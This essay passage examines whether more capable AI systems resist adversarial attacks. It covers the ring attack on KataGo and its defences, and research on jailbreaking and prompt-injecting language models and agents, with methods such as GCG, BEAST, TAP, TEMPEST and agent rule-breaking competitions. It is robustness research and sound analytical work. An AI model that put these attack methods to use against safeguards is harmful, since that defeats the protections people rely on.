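In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is normally safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once. When two opposing groups have trapped each other and neither has two eyes, the one with more liberties usually captures the other first, so a good player has to count liberties correctly.

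KataGo chooses its moves using a neural network and a search, as its creator, David Wu, explains in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo* (2026). The network takes in a board position, suggests plausible next moves and estimates each player's chance of winning. The search then plays out the suggested moves, has the network evaluate the resulting positions, and corrects the first estimates. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

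KataGo's network plays better with search than alone, so the program plays against itself using search, and the network trains to predict the moves made in those games. Repeating this many times makes both the network and the search stronger. Wu named the program after the *kata* of martial arts, sequences of movements that a student practises without an opponent.

Wang and colleagues estimated that the version of KataGo they attacked becomes stronger than the highest-rated human player at about 128 visits per move, according to a reader's comment on *Go has been un-solved* (later retitled *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*). At 512 visits, by their estimate, it is at least 500 rating points ahead, which corresponds to winning about 95% of games.

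### Training an opponent for KataGo

Wang and colleagues adapted the method used to train KataGo. Their adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of against itself. It learned only from its own turns, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

The adversary started with a random network. It would have lost nearly every game to a strong version of KataGo and learned little, so it first played early, weak versions. Whenever it won often enough, the researchers moved it on to a later version, and eventually they let KataGo search more deeply.

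Their first adversary exploited the scoring rules. A game ends when both players pass, and under the rules KataGo had trained with, an area doesn't count as a player's territory while enemy stones remain in it, even hopeless ones. The adversary left such stones in place and got KataGo to pass too early. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and this adversary lost all 1,000 games.

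They trained another adversary against the patched program, using 2,223 GPU-days (one GPU-day is one graphics chip running for a day), or about 14% of the compute spent on KataGo. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

### The encircled group

The attack works as follows:

1. The adversary builds a small group, and KataGo surrounds it.
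2. KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. The adversary surrounds the ring from the outside, so that the ring is trapped between the adversary's inner group and its outer stones.
4. KataGo has many chances to rescue the ring but plays elsewhere, and the adversary fills the ring's last liberties and captures it.

Losing so many stones at once decides the game. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

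Wu proposed an explanation in the discussion of *Go has been un-solved*. KataGo's network was convolutional, so information mostly spread from each point to its neighbours, one layer at a time. Such a network could count a group's liberties by passing a running total along the stones, for example by adding one liberty here to three from the east to get four. This works if the group has ends, but on a ring the total can travel all the way round and include the same liberties again. A ring with six liberties might then register as having 12.

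To check that the ring was responsible, Wu edited positions that KataGo misjudged so that the surrounding stones no longer linked up. The inner group was still trapped, but KataGo now judged the positions correctly. Wu was more than 70% confident that the main causes were the network's design and a shortage of examples. Large rings that affect the result probably occur in fewer than one game in 1,000, and they are rare enough in professional play to be reported in Go news.

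### A loop of winners

The results form a loop like rock-paper-scissors. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. Earlier researchers had argued that such loops should become rarer in real games as players get stronger. Wang and colleagues also found that giving the adversary more than 600 search visits per move did not help it, which suggests that it wins by exploiting KataGo's weakness rather than by searching deeply.

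Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. The same adversary, with no training against them, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, which are also superhuman. These rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs should win almost none of these games. The adversary was also at a disadvantage because it predicted its opponents' moves as if they were KataGo's. When Wu ran both programs and a third, MiniGo, on test positions, all three badly misjudged rings of stones.

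One member of the research team, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. Playing online, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that the team did not run. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other people have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt.

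Some readers objected that a computer had found the strategy, using a great deal of computation, and the human had only carried it out. The essay's author replied that chess players also prepare with computers, and that a person can only memorise a strategy general enough to apply in many positions. Who deserves the credit makes little difference to the argument about scale, because anyone can now use the weakness without repeating the computation, and the program became superhuman without learning to avoid it.

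In 2022 Timbers and others independently used a similar method against a private copy of AlphaZero, the system whose training method KataGo extends. According to Wang and colleagues, that attack won 90% of games when the program played without search and 65% when it had 800 visits. They estimate that with 800 visits the program was at least as strong as a top-200 professional and may have been superhuman. However, all these programs learned Go in similar ways, and Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

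### Three defences

KataGo's developers had not built it to resist attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three deliberate defences and trained new adversaries against each.

The KataGo project had introduced one of these defences. From December 2022, 0.08% of its self-play games started from positions with a ring attack already under way, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new KataGo network, even when KataGo had only 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

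Tseng and colleagues attacked a network from December 2023, which had received more than twice as much of this training. One adversary again won with rings. Another used an unrelated "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones as if it could capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, so a group of the adversary's stones that was effectively captured survives.

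The input to KataGo's network includes the fact that the recapture is illegal. But in the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a KataGo developer reports that the network's predictions in these positions stay the same when the repetition rule changes. The developer's best guess is that the network has overgeneralised, because the same shape is harmless in most real games.

In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks to its training data. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which built larger rings and beat the May 2024 network more than half the time.

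The second defence consisted of nine rounds of alternating training. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary until KataGo stopped improving, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo usually beat all the adversaries it had trained against. It still lost often to the ninth adversary, which had trained against it, and to a new adversary that had never played any of the earlier defended versions.

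The third defence replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. This might avoid the problem if convolutional networks misjudge rings because they pass information between neighbouring points. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch through self-play. With 32,768 visits it played at about the level of the best humans, and it won two of three games against professionals. But it was also vulnerable to attacks using rings. Even the original adversary, which had never trained against it, won 2.5% of games when the transformer had 512 visits.

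| Defence | Attack | Visits for the defended program | Games won by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen positions (December 2023) | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Chosen positions (December 2023) | New ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Chosen positions (May 2024) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | New adversary | 512 | 81% |
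| Nine rounds of adversarial training | New adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring adversary | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. The new adversary that faced the program from the nine rounds stopped improving after about 1,400 GPU-days, with a win rate of 4% at 4,096 visits, whereas the original attack on undefended KataGo had won 97%. But attackers still found a way to attack each defence successfully, often using a small fraction of the compute that had gone into the defended program. The ninth adversary used 26% as much compute as its target, and the new one used less than 5%. To a person, the rings differ only subtly and are all about equally easy to defend against.

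Ju, Wu and colleagues, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had more success with a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. They had the original adversary play from 24 positions that already contained a ring. It beat an ordinary convolutional network 70% of the time but the mixed network only 24%. The mixed network was also stronger in ordinary games, so here a better design improved both capability and robustness. But Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against it, and several of Tseng and colleagues' defences had also looked good until someone trained new adversaries against them.

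### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo has improved since those tests. Its training log records more than 95 million training games and, in April 2026, a large new network that became its strongest. In May, KataGo's release notes, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), announced experimental support for training transformers. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, later reported in *Transformers are here* that it had switched to KataGo's strongest transformer network and that the new network misread complicated fights less often. None of these announcements mentions an attack on the new networks, so it is unclear how they would do against an adversary trained to beat them.

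Wu told Go Magic that the problem of rings is still fundamentally unsolved. KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of ring positions it used to get wrong, because its training includes many more examples. But rings can differ in size, number of liberties, types of eye and nearby fights, and the network still misjudges some combinations. The interview appeared in March 2026, though it may have been recorded earlier, since the host dates the original research to "a year or two ago".

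Two events in the summer of 2026 show that ordinary playing strength differs from resistance to this trick. In July Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one, according to the Korean news report *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026). Shin received a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points. A Chinese report on the second game, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026), adds that Shin had five hours per game while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. Shin won that game by protecting his early lead, with no sign of a ring attack.

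Three games are a small sample, but they suggest that the best human needs a head start of about two stones against KataGo at that speed. The researcher who used the ring attack beat a KataGo bot after giving it a head start of nine stones.

In August the former world champion Ke Jie, who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, said in a livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by playing chaotic, foolish-looking moves, even when the program has nine extra stones. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes the remark but describes no match. Ke's claim fits the earlier results, but it is weak evidence about the 2026 networks.

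### Small networks and rare positions

Defenders of scaling say that KataGo's networks are tiny compared with language models. No experiment has properly tested this reply. A proper test would need a series of KataGo networks that differ only in size, each facing an adversary with the same training budget. Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would handle rings correctly.

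Wu's explanation partly supports the reply. Counting liberties correctly on a ring probably takes a more complex method that uses more of the network's capacity, and ordinary training does little to reinforce such a method because rings are so rare. A larger network might have enough spare capacity to learn it. But even the small networks became superhuman, so superhuman play evidently does not require counting these liberties correctly.

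A related reply is that the test was unfair because self-play almost never produced rings. That scarcity is probably a large part of the cause. Convolutional networks have been ruled out as the explanation, so Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself. When a program plays only against an opponent with the same tendencies and blind spots, its training does little to push it to explore strategies that neither would use.

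Even if rings mattered in only one game in 10,000, a run of 95 million games would contain about 9,500 examples, far more than a person would need to learn about them. Playing ten times as many games would produce ten times as many rings, but they would make up the same share of the training data, so the network would still gain little on average from learning about them. Scale helps here only if the larger network or longer training makes such rare cases worth learning.

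Other training methods might do better, such as training against a varied population of opponents or aiming for a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Methods of the second kind have beaten professional poker players and can handle Stratego, a board game with even more possible lines of play than Go. Wang and colleagues regard both approaches as promising. If they work, robustness will have come from changing what the program trains to do, whereas the strong version of the argument requires it to come from more of the same training.

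### How much search helps

KataGo can also use more inference-time compute by searching longer before it moves, but this helps only slowly against the original attack. Wang and colleagues report that the adversary won every game when KataGo did not search, 97.3% at 4,096 visits per move, 82% at a million and 72% at ten million. KataGo's share of wins thus rose from 2.7% to 28% with about 2,400 times as many visits. The win rates at a million and ten million visits come from 50 games each, so they are uncertain by more than ten percentage points either way. At ten million visits, a single move takes over an hour on a powerful home computer.

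Search probably helps so little because it relies on the same network. When KataGo searches a few moves ahead, the ring is still on the board, and the network misjudges the new position as badly as the old one. Search reveals the misjudgment only in lines of play that reach the capture. The gift attack needs only two or three moves, and search defends against it more easily.

Search helps a program more if it has also trained against attacks. The new adversary trained against Tseng and colleagues' second defence won 81% of games when the program used 512 visits and 4% when it used 4,096. But the May 2024 network still lost more than half its games to the larger ring at 65,536 visits. A perfect search to the end of every game would remove all such weaknesses, but nobody can run one for Go.

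### The missing concept

Perhaps the most natural reply is that KataGo never learned the concept of a ring. If so, its vulnerability is a lack of capability, and the attack doesn't refute the argument that scale will remove it.

The diagnosis is probably right. Tseng and colleagues likewise conclude that the best Go programs fail to represent a feature that amateurs easily learn. Wu's edited positions support this without relying on anyone winning a game, so the claim that KataGo did not understand rings is not circular.

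The diagnosis supports the premise that attacks work because models do not understand their task, but it weakens the argument overall because it undermines the premise that scale supplies the understanding. KataGo trained for over 15,000 GPU-days, going from random play to well beyond the best humans, without learning a concept that a teacher can easily explain to a novice. It didn't need the concept to become superhuman, because rings are so rare that a program can misjudge them and still win almost every ordinary game.

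The adversary trained against the newest KataGo network also worked well on one from about a quarter of the way through training, but not on a still earlier and weaker one. An attack developed against that early network did not work well on the later ones. Training seems to have replaced old weaknesses with new ones. If it had only removed weaknesses, the earliest network should have had all the weaknesses of the newest. Some of the difference may be because the adversary had learned to steer the play of one particular version.

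KataGo had other weaknesses besides its trouble with rings. It passed too early, and it gave away stones because its network made no use of a rule it received as input. Nobody could list the missing concepts in advance, even if each failure could be described afterwards as the lack of just one more. Go players, including professionals, had trained with KataGo and analysed their games with it since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited these weaknesses before.

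A better defence of the argument would measure understanding by how quickly a system learns new concepts, not by how well it plays. Rings can trick people at first too, as Wu told Go Magic, but people usually grasp the idea after a few examples, while networks seem to need examples of nearly every variation. A system that learned as quickly as people do might lose to a ring once and then avoid the trap in all its forms. KataGo can't be used to test this, because its network does not change during play and has learned only Go. But becoming far better at Go did not give KataGo the ability to learn from a few examples, so anyone defending the argument needs another reason to expect that ability to come with scale.

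## Whether more capable language models are harder to fool

Researchers have attacked a series of language models that differ mainly in size, which nobody has yet done with KataGo. Such attacks test the premise about scale more directly. Other studies compare the capability and robustness of models from many companies, or follow one company's models from release to release.

In most of this evidence, the effects of capability are hard to separate from those of safety training, because companies usually give their strongest models the most safety training. Comparing models of different sizes within one family reduces the problem, because researchers can train every size the same way. When models come from different companies or releases, outsiders rarely know how much safety training each one received.

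### Larger models without safety training

Howe and colleagues made the most thorough comparison of model sizes, using two families of open models. Pythia is a research family of ten models, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text. Qwen2.5 is a much stronger family, and they tested versions with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. For most of the tests, they replaced the last part of each model, which chooses the next word, with one that chooses between two labels. This reduced the smallest Pythia model to 7.6 million parameters. They then trained the models on 20,000 examples of each task.

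Two of the six labelling tasks were detecting spam emails and telling whether a film review from the website IMDB is positive. Two more used people's judgements of which chatbot reply was more helpful or more harmless. The last two were simple puzzles invented by the researchers, in which the model had to say whether two passwords match or whether one word is longer than another.

For each input, all three attacks search for new text to add to the end. The simplest tries ten random tokens at a time until one set works or the search budget runs out. GCG, a white-box attack, also adds ten tokens, but it calculates which replacements are most likely to increase the model's error. BEAST adds 25 tokens one by one and keeps the seven most promising versions at each step.

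The smallest Pythia model classified about 86% of unattacked film reviews correctly, and the largest about 96%. Howe and colleagues count only inputs that a model got right before the attack, so this gap does not distort the results.

The GCG attack fooled the smallest Pythia model on almost 100% of film reviews and the largest on fewer than 20%. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Larger models were no more robust than small ones on the word-length puzzle. Larger Qwen2.5 models seemed somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam.

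On the word-length task, the largest Pythia model got 96% of answers right and the smallest got 88%, yet the largest was no harder to fool. A defender of scaling could discount the spam result because even the smallest model sorted 98% of unattacked emails correctly, which left larger models little room to improve, but that objection does not apply to word length.

Larger models took more compute to attack, because every attempt requires running the model. Larger Pythia models also took more attempts, but Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took about the same number. An attacker with a fixed amount of compute might therefore give up after fewer attempts on a large model, even if each attempt is just as likely to work.

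How robust a model looks also depends heavily on the attack. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested a reward model with 3 billion parameters, the kind of model that scores a chatbot's answers during its training. They used 100 prompts on which the model already scored a good answer above three bad ones. When they edited a bad answer step by step, up to 512 times, it outscored the good one in 93% to 99% of cases, depending on how they chose the edits. But when they inserted an unrelated sentence into a good answer, its score rose only 2.33% of the time. Because results for the same model can differ this much between attacks, a trend with size that holds for one attack may not hold for another. Tamber and colleagues also warn that a small limit on the number of edits makes models look misleadingly robust.

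### What larger models gain from adversarial training

According to the middle version of the argument, robustness training will work well enough once models are capable. Howe and colleagues tested this by training their models against the GCG attack in rounds. In each round they generated 200 new attacks on the current version of the model, then trained it on 1,000 examples, some attacked and some ordinary. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% at every model size.

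Larger models needed fewer rounds to become equally robust, so they learned more from each example. But each round takes more compute on a larger model, and the larger models used more compute in total. Large models that began with an advantage kept it but didn't extend it, which supports the middle version of the argument less strongly than a growing advantage would have.

Training against GCG also protected models of every size against BEAST, a weaker attack. Larger models had the advantage Gleave described when the attacker moved the hostile text away from the end of the prompt, but no model resisted reliably when the text was at the very beginning. Small models did gain more from training on random tokens, which gave them some protection against GCG but did little for large models.

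Howe and colleagues also compared the costs of attack and defence. On the spam task, they measured how much compute an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time, and how this amount grows as the developer spends more on adversarial training. They plotted both on logarithmic scales and fitted a line for each model size. If the line's slope is s, then multiplying the training compute by k multiplies the attacker's compute by

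k^s.

With a slope of 1, the attacker has to double spending whenever the developer does. The slope was below 1 for every model size, which favours the attacker. At a slope of 0.5, for example, the attacker would only have to double spending when the developer quadrupled theirs.

However, the lines for larger models were higher, meaning that these models took more compute to attack after the same amount of adversarial training. If this trend continues, attacking a large enough model will eventually take more compute than defending it. This is probably the most encouraging result for the middle version of the argument in language models, though it depends on extrapolating well beyond the sizes tested. The lines were also less steep when the attacker used a method that the training had not covered, so additional training helped the developer less.

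### Safety training that works better at scale

In a separate test, Howe and colleagues attacked versions of Qwen2.5 that had already learned to refuse harmful requests. Each larger model was harder to attack than the one before. They think this is because larger models learn more from each example in safety training.

An early Anthropic study, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), separated size from training more directly. People tried to get harmful answers out of models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, and the researchers collected 38,961 of these attacks. Each size came in four versions:

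- a plain model that only predicted text
- a model with instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless
- a model that wrote several answers, from which a filter chose the least harmful
- a model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of answers people prefer

Only the models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew. The other types showed no trend with size. Three sizes are too few to show the shape of a trend, but the contrast between types fits the middle version of the argument well. Someone who had tested only the models trained on human feedback would have wrongly concluded that size makes models robust.

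Greater size does not always make safety training more effective. Young (2025), in *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*, attacked two open models from OpenAI, one with 21 billion parameters and the other with 117 billion. The attacking program, TEMPEST, holds several conversations with its target at once, drops the ones that are going badly and continues the rest. It got harmful answers to 78 of 100 requests from the smaller model and 73 from the larger, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It used about 24,000 queries against each model, so the larger one was not noticeably harder to attack.

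Attack success rates can differ far more between developers than between model sizes. In a small test of seven models, *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports a rate of 30.8% for Meta's Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters and 18.4% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, compared with 62.0% for a Mistral model with 7 billion.

### Capability across companies

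Parameter counts are a poor guide to capability when models come from different companies, so some researchers use benchmark scores instead. The UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with how well they resisted attacks from a public competition. GPQA scores statistically accounted for 9.7% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097), a correlation of about 0.31.

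*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition in which almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules in 44 scenarios. In one scenario, a shopping assistant knew that its user was 14 years old, and the attacker had to make it buy a gun. The organisers then replayed 4,700 of the best attacks on 19 models. A single attempt made a model break its rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, and most models failed in nearly all of them within 10 to 100 attempts.

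In some pairs of models, capability and robustness are only loosely related. GPT-4.5 is about ten times as large as GPT-4o and does better on benchmarks, but it was not correspondingly more robust. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini were similarly capable, but attacks succeeded against them at substantially different rates.

Dziemian and colleagues found nearly the same relationship in their later competition. The correlation between GPQA scores and attack success was −0.31, so more capable models were slightly harder to attack. But attackers succeeded in 8.5% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% on Kimi K2, even though both models scored around 85% on GPQA.

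Neither competition shows that capability makes no difference. With only 13 models, a correlation at least as strong as −0.31 would appear about 30% of the time even if there were no relationship. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.74, a strong tendency for more capable models to resist attacks, to 0.29, a slight tendency the other way. The data are strong evidence only against a nearly perfect relationship, in which capability alone would predict robustness.

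Safety training makes the correlation between capability and robustness harder to interpret. If the most capable models also get the most safety training, the correlation should exaggerate the effect of capability alone, so a weak correlation counts more heavily against the strong version of the argument than it first appears to. But companies also differ in how much they invest in safety training, and those differences could hide a real benefit of capability. The UK AI Security Institute thinks the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on the effort and resources its developer puts into them.

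Comparisons between models from the same company avoid some of this noise, and they give more support to the idea that capability improves robustness. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 0.5% of attempts, against the less capable Sonnet 4.5 in 1.0%, and against Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three, in 1.3%. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was more capable and more robust than the older Nova 1 Premier. However, outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic gave all three Claude models the same safety training, and Haiku was the only one that reasoned at length before answering.

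Researchers also took attacks that had succeeded against one model and replayed them on the others. Those that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the sampled attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. Opus had apparently lost weaknesses that other models still had, whereas KataGo's training seems partly to have replaced old weaknesses with new ones. However, only 44 of the replayed attacks were ones that had broken Opus, and participants had spent only a few weeks searching it for weaknesses.

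An agent can also have a low attack success rate because it stops working, not because it resists attacks. Such an agent is hard to hijack but useless, like a chatbot that refuses every request. *INFUSE* (2026) tested prompt injection on 19 models and counted an average of 19.6% of the attacked runs as compromised. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a rate of 3.2%, but many of its runs had hit a spending limit and stopped early. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a rate of 8.4%, but the share of users' tasks it completed fell from 75.0% to 52.6% under attack.

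### Yesterday's attacks and today's

The best evidence that capability brings robustness comes from older tests. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated which safety benchmarks simply measure capability. They combined the results of 12 ordinary benchmarks into one capability score for each of 26 chat models. This score is the single number that best captures the differences between the models, and it accounts for about 70% of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by safety, and calculated how well the rankings agreed. 100% means that the rankings are identical, and a negative figure means that more capable models tend to be less safe.

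| Test | Agreement with capability |
|---|---|
| ANLI: questions written to fool earlier models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE: misspelt, reworded or padded questions | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++: similar changes, with stronger attacks | 45.8% |
| GCG jailbreaks | −28.4% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| Jailbreaks written by an AI attacker (TAP) | −42.8% |

ANLI contains questions that people wrote and kept because they fooled BERT and RoBERTa, leading language models of the late 2010s. For a model from 2024, these former adversarial examples are just difficult questions, and more capable models answer more of them correctly. Greater capability did remove these weaknesses, as the scaling argument predicts, but an attacker can look for new questions that fool the newer model.

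The negative figures for jailbreaks go further than the results of the two competitions, because they imply that more capable models were somewhat easier to jailbreak. Only the figure for TAP is too large to attribute easily to chance. The jailbreak figures probably differ from the competition results partly because Ren and colleagues included some very weak models, such as one with 0.5 billion parameters. A model like that may fail to follow a complicated jailbreak, or may write an answer too poor to count as harmful. GPT-3.5 Turbo was similarly protected from requests in Base64 because it usually could not read them. The agents in the competitions were all capable enough to do what attackers wanted, so this protection mattered less.

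Ren and colleagues found the same split in image classifiers. Accuracy on ordinary photographs correlated almost perfectly (97.9%) with accuracy on a fixed collection of natural photographs that had confused earlier networks. Among 63 adversarially trained networks, accuracy on ordinary photographs correlated negatively (−41.8%) with accuracy under an attack that calculated new changes to the images for each network. Better models tend to do better on a fixed test, but not against an attack that adapts to them.

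### Mistakes without an attacker

Greater capability should at least help with the ordinary confusion of office work, where nobody is trying to deceive the model. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, tested this with ten leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. They took 25 tasks from each of two collections of realistic agent work and altered the information the agent received. Some alterations removed a necessary fact, some added irrelevant material, and others introduced an error, such as a wrong description of a software tool.

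An AI model made these alterations according to fixed categories, without searching for the ones that would do the most harm to a particular target, so they are not adversarial examples in the usual sense. A checker also discarded any that made the task impossible. The results therefore measure how well an agent copes with messy information, which is closer to capability than to worst-case robustness.

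Every model did worse on the altered tasks, and average scores fell by 21.8% on one collection and 26.4% on the other. On average, the three most capable models lost less than half as much as the others. But with only ten models, the relationship between capability and the size of the loss was too weak to distinguish from chance. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash were one point apart on the capability index that Xu and colleagues used, yet on one collection Pro lost 4.4% of its score and Flash lost 46.6%.

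The small number of tasks makes the figures for individual models unreliable. Even so, a general capability score did not predict well which agents would cope with ordinary errors. The same score is probably not a much better predictor of how they cope with errors an attacker has chosen.

The failures suggest one reason. Xu and colleagues read 30 cases in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed the original task but failed the altered one. It rarely questioned the altered information and often passed it on without checking. An agent can be very good at using what it reads without routinely questioning it, which helps an attacker who plants false instructions in an email.

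### From one release to the next

New models sometimes resist attacks much better than their predecessors, and people who expect models to become robust often point to this. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed the attacks they had collected, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison is biased in favour of the newer model, because participants had developed some of the attacks against Gemini 2.5 Pro and none against Gemini 3 Pro. The UK AI Security Institute needed about 40 times as long to jailbreak one leading system as another released six months earlier, an improvement it links to added safeguards.

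Other releases brought little or no improvement. In the seven-model test, attacks succeeded 17.2% of the time against Llama 3 and 18.4% against Llama 3.1, both with 8 billion parameters. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* also compares models by release date and reports limited progress in robustness, even though newer models were more capable.

Young's study has some relevance here, but it compares models from different companies rather than successive releases. It covers ten models from eight developers, with 12 billion to a trillion parameters. The developers of the TEMPEST attack had reported success rates of 97% against GPT-4 and 100% against GPT-3.5 Turbo. Eight months after they published the method, it still succeeded on 96% to 100% of requests against six of Young's ten models. The attack succeeded every time against both Google's Gemma 3, with 12 billion parameters, and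 Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion. The correlation between model size and attack success was −0.12, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Young used DeepSeek V3.1 both to write the attacks and to judge whether they had worked, and it was also one of the ten targets. A separate safety classifier agreed with DeepSeek's judgements 79% of the time in a sample, and in most disagreements only DeepSeek classed the answer as harmful. The true success rates may therefore be a little lower. A more serious limitation is that when an attack nearly always works, its success rate cannot show which of two models is more robust. The number of queries is more informative. Mistral Large 3 gave harmful answers to all 100 requests after 893 queries in total, while Cogito 2.1, which is almost the same size, took 10,325 queries to reach 96.

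*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) looks more closely at successive releases. Franco, who heads a security laboratory at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests. An AI attacker used two methods on all three models. In tree search (the TAP method in Ren and colleagues' table), it tried many versions of a request and developed those that came closest to working. In persuasion, it rewrote the request only once, for example by appealing to authority. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five AI judges from different companies considered the answer harmful.

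| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, both methods together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Share of attempts that got any answer | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search, answered attempts only | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion, answered attempts only | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Robustness improved from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, then fell below Opus 4.8's level with the third model. Each overall rate is based on 15,652 attempts, so chance cannot explain the changes. Much of Fable 5's advantage against tree search came from how often it gave no answer. When it did answer, tree search worked almost as often as it did on Opus 4.8. Against persuasion, Fable 5 was much more robust than the other two models even when it answered.

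The reported fall from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is less certain. Franco added Fable 5.1 some months later and used a newer AI attacker, which may have been more effective. Franco argues that a better attacker should have helped both methods about equally, but among answered attempts, the success rate of persuasion rose almost 14-fold and that of tree search by only a quarter. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because a single persuasive message depends entirely on how well the attacker writes, while a tree search can make up for poor writing by trying again. Running the new attacker on Fable 5 would settle the question, but Franco has not done so.

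The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 also depends on how strict the judges are. If the agreement of only one or two of them is enough, Opus 4.8 becomes the least robust of the three. Fable 5 is the most robust by every standard. (This does not conflict with FAR.AI's finding that Fable 5 withstood its attacks, because FAR.AI measured the cost of jailbreaking a model *reliably*, and Franco counted every single success.)

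Anthropic is unlikely to have released a Fable 5.1 that was less capable than Fable 5, so if robustness did fall between them, capability did not determine it. On requests that endangered children, the success rate of tree search fell with every release, from 18.6% to 10.2% and then 5.5%. But on requests for help with psychological manipulation, Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers to 45.6% of attempts, the worst result for any model on any type of request. A general gain in understanding should have helped with both, so improvement on one and a steep decline on the other look more like the result of particular choices in safety training.

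## Whether longer reasoning makes models harder to fool

A model can also do better without further training if it reasons for longer before it answers. This use of inference-time compute resembles deeper search in Go, which helped KataGo against the ring attack only slowly. Longer reasoning in language models has produced the best evidence so far for the scaling argument, because models given more time sometimes resist attacks they were not trained to resist.

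### Arithmetic with a saboteur

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, two early reasoning models. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before giving its answer. The researchers varied how much the models reasoned, as a developer would to improve ordinary performance, and did no adversarial training for the tasks in the study.

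The simplest tasks were sums such as 74 + 98. The prompt included an instruction to ignore everything between two markers, where the attacker could write almost anything. The attacker wanted the model to answer 42, one more than the right answer, or seven times the right answer.

The researchers also varied the strength of the attacks. In the many-shot attack, they filled the prompt with more and more worked examples that ended in the wrong answer. In another, an AI attacker had up to 25 attempts and learned how each one had failed. A third, white-box attack used "soft tokens", which are lists of numbers fed directly into the network in place of words.

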